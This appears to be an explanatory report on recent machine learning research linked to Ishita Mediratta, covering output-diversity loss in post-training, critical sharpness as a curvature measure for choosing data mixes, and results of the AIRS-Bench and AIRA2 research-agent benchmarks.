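*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports how much this trade-off can vary. The experiments used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained with rewards from automatic checks of its answers. On the PantryPlan task, the largest penalty kept diversity at 0.93, close to the starting model's 0.91, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight tries. On another task, MathIR, the model solved 21% with the same penalty, compared with 82% with a method that replays correct answers from earlier in training.

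A weak penalty can also make a model less adaptable. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism. The weaker the penalty, the less reliably the models chose the other side's answer when told to.

These papers studied different tasks from the 2023 paper, so they do not explain its result. But that result was probably specific to its setup and is poor evidence that KL penalties reduce diversity in general.

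### Does the lost diversity matter?

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) measured diversity among outputs of adequate quality, because a varied set of programs is not much use if most of them crash. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two valid programs counted as different if their results differed.

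Suppose an SFT model and an RLHF model each write 32 programs. The SFT model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them distinct, and the RLHF model writes 25, 15 of them distinct. The RLHF model repeats itself more, but it still produces more distinct valid programs.

The researchers found that, in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, models trained with reinforcement learning scored about 2.5 standard deviations higher than SFT models on this kind of diversity. Their valid programs alone were less diverse, by about 3.1 standard deviations, but they produced so many more valid programs that they still scored higher overall. Models trained with reinforcement learning also scored higher in creative writing under the same approach, by about 2.8 standard deviations, although there an AI judge assessed both the quality of the stories and their similarity.

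These findings weaken one of the 2023 paper's recommendations. Kirk and colleagues suggested that SFT may be preferable when users need varied outputs, and gave story generation as an example. That advice still makes sense if someone will sort through the outputs and weak ones do little harm. If most outputs have to be usable, a model trained with reinforcement learning is probably the better choice for stories and programs.

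The 2023 paper also measured diversity only from the SFT stage onwards, so it could not show how much SFT had removed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked diversity throughout the post-training of OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the original model's diversity.

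| Version of OLMo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. Think's diversity probably fell steeply because its SFT examples came from only two other AI models, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model, however, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of those sources. The reinforcement learning used automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so the table does not show that RLHF is harmless. RL-Zero kept nearly all its diversity but was much less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of the school maths problems in one benchmark, compared with 93% for Think.

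Karouzos and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss came from wrong answers disappearing. The share was more than 90% on HumanEval, a programming test; around 40% on maths problems; and only 17% on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey explicit rules such as a required format. The rest came from correct answers becoming less varied.

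## What has Mediratta published from Meta since the residency?

Mediratta describes the New York job as building foundation models for multimodal data, but none of Mediratta's publications is about such models. After the two ICLR papers, preprinted in late 2023, dblp's *Ishita Mediratta* page lists nothing until January 2026. Mediratta has co-written three papers since then. One studies how language models behave during training, and the other two are about AI agents that do machine learning research. The multimodal work may have gone into models that Meta kept internal or released without a paper crediting Mediratta, but there is no public evidence either way.

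### Why curvature limits the learning rate

Training changes a network's parameters to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Gradient descent, the basic method, computes the slope of the loss at the current parameters and takes a step downhill. The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the parameters change. Where curvature is high, a long step can overshoot the minimum and increase the loss.

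An example with a single parameter, θ, shows where the limit lies. Let the loss be L(θ) = ½λθ², where λ is the curvature. The lowest point is at θ = 0 and the slope is λθ, so one step gives

θ_new = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

The parameter gets closer to 0 only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so η has to be below 2/λ. If λ is 4, the limit is 0.5. Starting from θ = 1, where the loss is 2, different learning rates have these effects:

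| Learning rate | θ after one step | Loss after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | 3.92 |

At 0.6 the next step goes to 1.96, where the loss is 7.68, and each later step makes things worse.

A language model has billions of parameters, and its loss curves more in some directions than in others. Researchers usually measure the curvature in the direction where it is greatest, called Hessian sharpness after the Hessian matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Measuring it can take hundreds of iterations, which sometimes fail to converge. It also needs second derivatives, which some of the fast software for training language models cannot compute. Most studies have therefore used networks of around 10 million parameters.

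### A cheaper measure of curvature

Kalra and colleagues studied a substitute called critical sharpness. They look for the critical learning rate, η_c, which is the smallest learning rate at which the next training step would raise the loss. Critical sharpness is 2/η_c. In the example above, η_c is 0.5, so critical sharpness is 4, which matches the true curvature.

To find η_c, they try a learning rate, then keep doubling or halving it until one value lowers the loss and another raises it. They then repeatedly test the midpoint until the two bounds are within about 6% of each other. In the example, 0.3 lowers the loss and 0.6 raises it, so they would next try 0.45, which lowers it, and then 0.525, which raises it. Each trial needs only a forward pass, which means running the model on some text and measuring the loss. Five or six passes are usually enough because the previous result gives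 a good starting guess.

Critical sharpness measures curvature only in the direction of the next training step. For gradient descent on a loss shaped like the example but with many parameters, it is a weighted average of the curvatures in different directions, with more weight on steeper directions. If a loss has curvatures of 10 and 1 in two directions and the slope is equal in both, critical sharpness is 5.5 and Hessian sharpness is 10. Critical sharpness can therefore be low even when the loss curves sharply in a direction in which the model is barely moving.

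### What happened in larger models

Studies of small networks had found that, with a constant learning rate, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches the limit of 2/η, then hovers around it. Researchers call the rise progressive sharpening and the limit the edge of stability. At a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the limit is 200.

The limit is different for AdamW, a common method for training language models that rescales the step for each parameter and shrinks the parameters slightly each time. Kalra and colleagues derived it as

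(2/η − γ) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of the shrinking and β₁ sets how much of the previous steps' direction carries over. With β₁ at 0.9, the second factor is 19. The curvature in this formula is the curvature after AdamW's rescaling.

The team tested critical sharpness at three scales. In small image classifiers, it stayed almost flat early in training while Hessian sharpness was already rising, at least when each step used the whole training set. The two measures matched better in language models of about 100 million parameters, where both rose and responded similarly to changes in the learning rate.

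In the largest test, the team measured critical sharpness in saved copies of OLMo 2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Critical sharpness fell quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pre-training, which used 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and through mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text. This was the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a language model of that size. This evidence is less direct than the small-scale evidence because the team did not report Hessian sharpness for this model and used batches of text about 60 times smaller than in the original training.

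### Choosing a data mix

Kalra and colleagues also used the measure to study forgetting. A model trained further on maths may get worse at what it learned before, so developers usually mix in some of the original data. The team worked out how large a training step on a given mix could be before it raised the loss on other material.

Even small steps raised the loss on general web text when the mix was mostly maths, while the loss on maths and other tests limited the step size when the mix was almost all web text. The largest step that was safe on every test came at about 70% web text.

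They then trained OLMo 2 7B on 1 billion tokens with different mixes and learning rates. School maths scores were highest with little web text and a high learning rate, but this combination lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The best compromise was about 60% web text, close to the predicted 70%. The prediction needed no training runs, so the method could save developers a lot of trial and error. But the team tested only one model on two benchmarks, and did not test its other prediction, that about 60% web text would also suit OLMo 2's full mid-training mix, for which the model's developers had used 47%.

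Dayal Singh Kalra, from the University of Maryland, did the work as an intern at Meta. Mediratta is fourth of seven authors, and the paper does not list individual contributions. The second to fifth names are in alphabetical order, so that position is weak evidence of how much Mediratta contributed.

### How AIRS-Bench tests research agents

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) introduced 20 tasks that test whether AI agents can match the best published results in machine learning. Mediratta is not one of the five joint first authors and is listed 27th of 37, in a long stretch of names ordered alphabetically. Raileanu, a frequent co-author of Mediratta's, is also an author.

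The team searched public leaderboards for datasets whose best result was published between 2020 and 2025. They checked each result against its paper and built about 100 tasks. Running them all would have taken too much computing power, so they chose 20 that gave agents nearly the same average scores as the full set. The tasks include answering questions about financial reports, predicting properties of molecules, writing code and forecasting taxi demand.

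For each task, an agent gets a description, training data, the test questions without their answers, and the scoring code. It has 24 hours on one H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to write and run code that trains a model. It must then submit a file with the model's predictions for the test questions. The agent may use pretrained models, but it gets no starting code and no information about the published method.

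Since the tasks use different measures, the team converts each result to a common scale on which 0 is the worst score by any agent and 1 is the published best:

NS = (φ(s) − φ(s_min)) / (φ(s_sota) − φ(s_min)), with φ(s) = −log₁₀|s − s_opt|

Here s is the agent's score, s_min the worst score, s_sota the published best and s_opt the best score possible. Because of the logarithm, equal proportional cuts in the remaining error raise the normalised score by equal amounts. Suppose the worst agent gets 50% of answers right, the published best is 95%, and a new agent gets 90%. The new agent has cut the error from 50% to 10%, so its normalised score is 0.70, compared with 0.89 on a linear scale. A run with no valid submission counts as 0.

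### How often agents beat the published results

The February 2026 paper tested 14 agents, each a combination of a language model and a program that organises its work. The models included GPT-4o, o3-mini and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. The best agent averaged 0.40, and only a little over half of all runs produced a valid submission. Only 1.58% of results were better than the published best. They came from four tasks:

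| Task | Published best | Best agent result |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy) | 0.905 | 0.931 |
| How similar are two sentences? (rank correlation) | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| What does a pronoun refer to? (accuracy) | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Ride demand and prices in New York (error, lower is better) | 1.185 | 1.153 |

In the first task, the published method fine-tuned one language model, RoBERTa. The agent competently applied well-known techniques, fine-tuning both RoBERTa and a newer model, DeBERTa, and training a third, simple model to combine their predictions.

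Some of the records were also fairly easy to beat. The pronoun record dated from 2020, and the agent beat it with ordinary fine-tuning of a 2021 model. The ride forecasting record was set by a general forecasting model that had not trained on that dataset, while the agent trained a model specifically for it. A task counted as a success if any one of many runs beat the record, so luck could have helped where the margin was small.

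### AIRA2 and later results

In March 2026, Hambardzumyan and colleagues reported that their AIRA2 agent had beaten the best published result on six of the 20 tasks, while the 14 earlier agents combined had done so on four. Mediratta is tenth of the paper's 25 authors and is not among the six who share equal credit.

AIRA2 keeps a collection of candidate solutions and repeatedly has agents improve one or combine two. Eight agents work at once, each with its own chip, and can run code and fix errors before submitting. The main tests used 30 competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate models. After 24 hours, AIRA2 ranked above 81.5% of human entries on average, compared with 72.7% for the strongest rival system.

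Much of that lead came from extra computing, since AIRA2 used eight chips and the rival used one. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used as many chip-hours as the rival used in 24 hours, it scored 71.7%. The rival won a bronze medal or better in more of its runs (79% against 72% at 24 hours), though AIRA2 won far more golds.

The paper's most useful finding concerns a generalisation gap, a recurring subject in Mediratta's work. Earlier research agents often got worse on test data the longer they searched, even as the scores they gave themselves improved. Researchers had blamed overfitting, but each agent had scored itself on its own split of the data, so a lucky split or a bug could make a poor solution look excellent. AIRA2 instead scores every solution on the same hidden data and shows the agents only the score.

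With an earlier Gemini model, hidden scoring raised AIRA2's average placing from 56.8% to 71.8% at 24 hours. By 72 hours the average had reached 76.0% with hidden scoring but had not improved without it. Test results kept improving even when the team chose the final solution using the same scores that had guided the search. This is good evidence that unreliable scoring, not memorisation, caused most of the earlier decline, although longer searches could still produce real overfitting.

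The newest AIRS-Bench results are from *AI Research Preference Models* (August 2026), which Mediratta did not co-write. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used AIRA2's hidden scoring and Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model. Their basic agent averaged 0.684 with the same 24-hour limit on one chip.

They then had the agent propose 15 possible next experiments at each step, and used the same language model to compare them in pairs and pick one to run. This raised the average to 0.711. Letting the model run small pilot experiments before most of its choices raised it to 0.729, and the two versions together set new records on two tasks. Running all 15 experiments every time and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the pilot version got about 70% of the possible gain with far less compute.

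The rise from 0.40 to 0.729 in six months is large, though the two figures may not be exactly comparable because the zero point depends on the worst agent tested. Lupidi and colleagues called the benchmark "far from saturated" in February. By August, an agent using a fairly small open model was much closer to the published records on average, and stronger models would probably do better.
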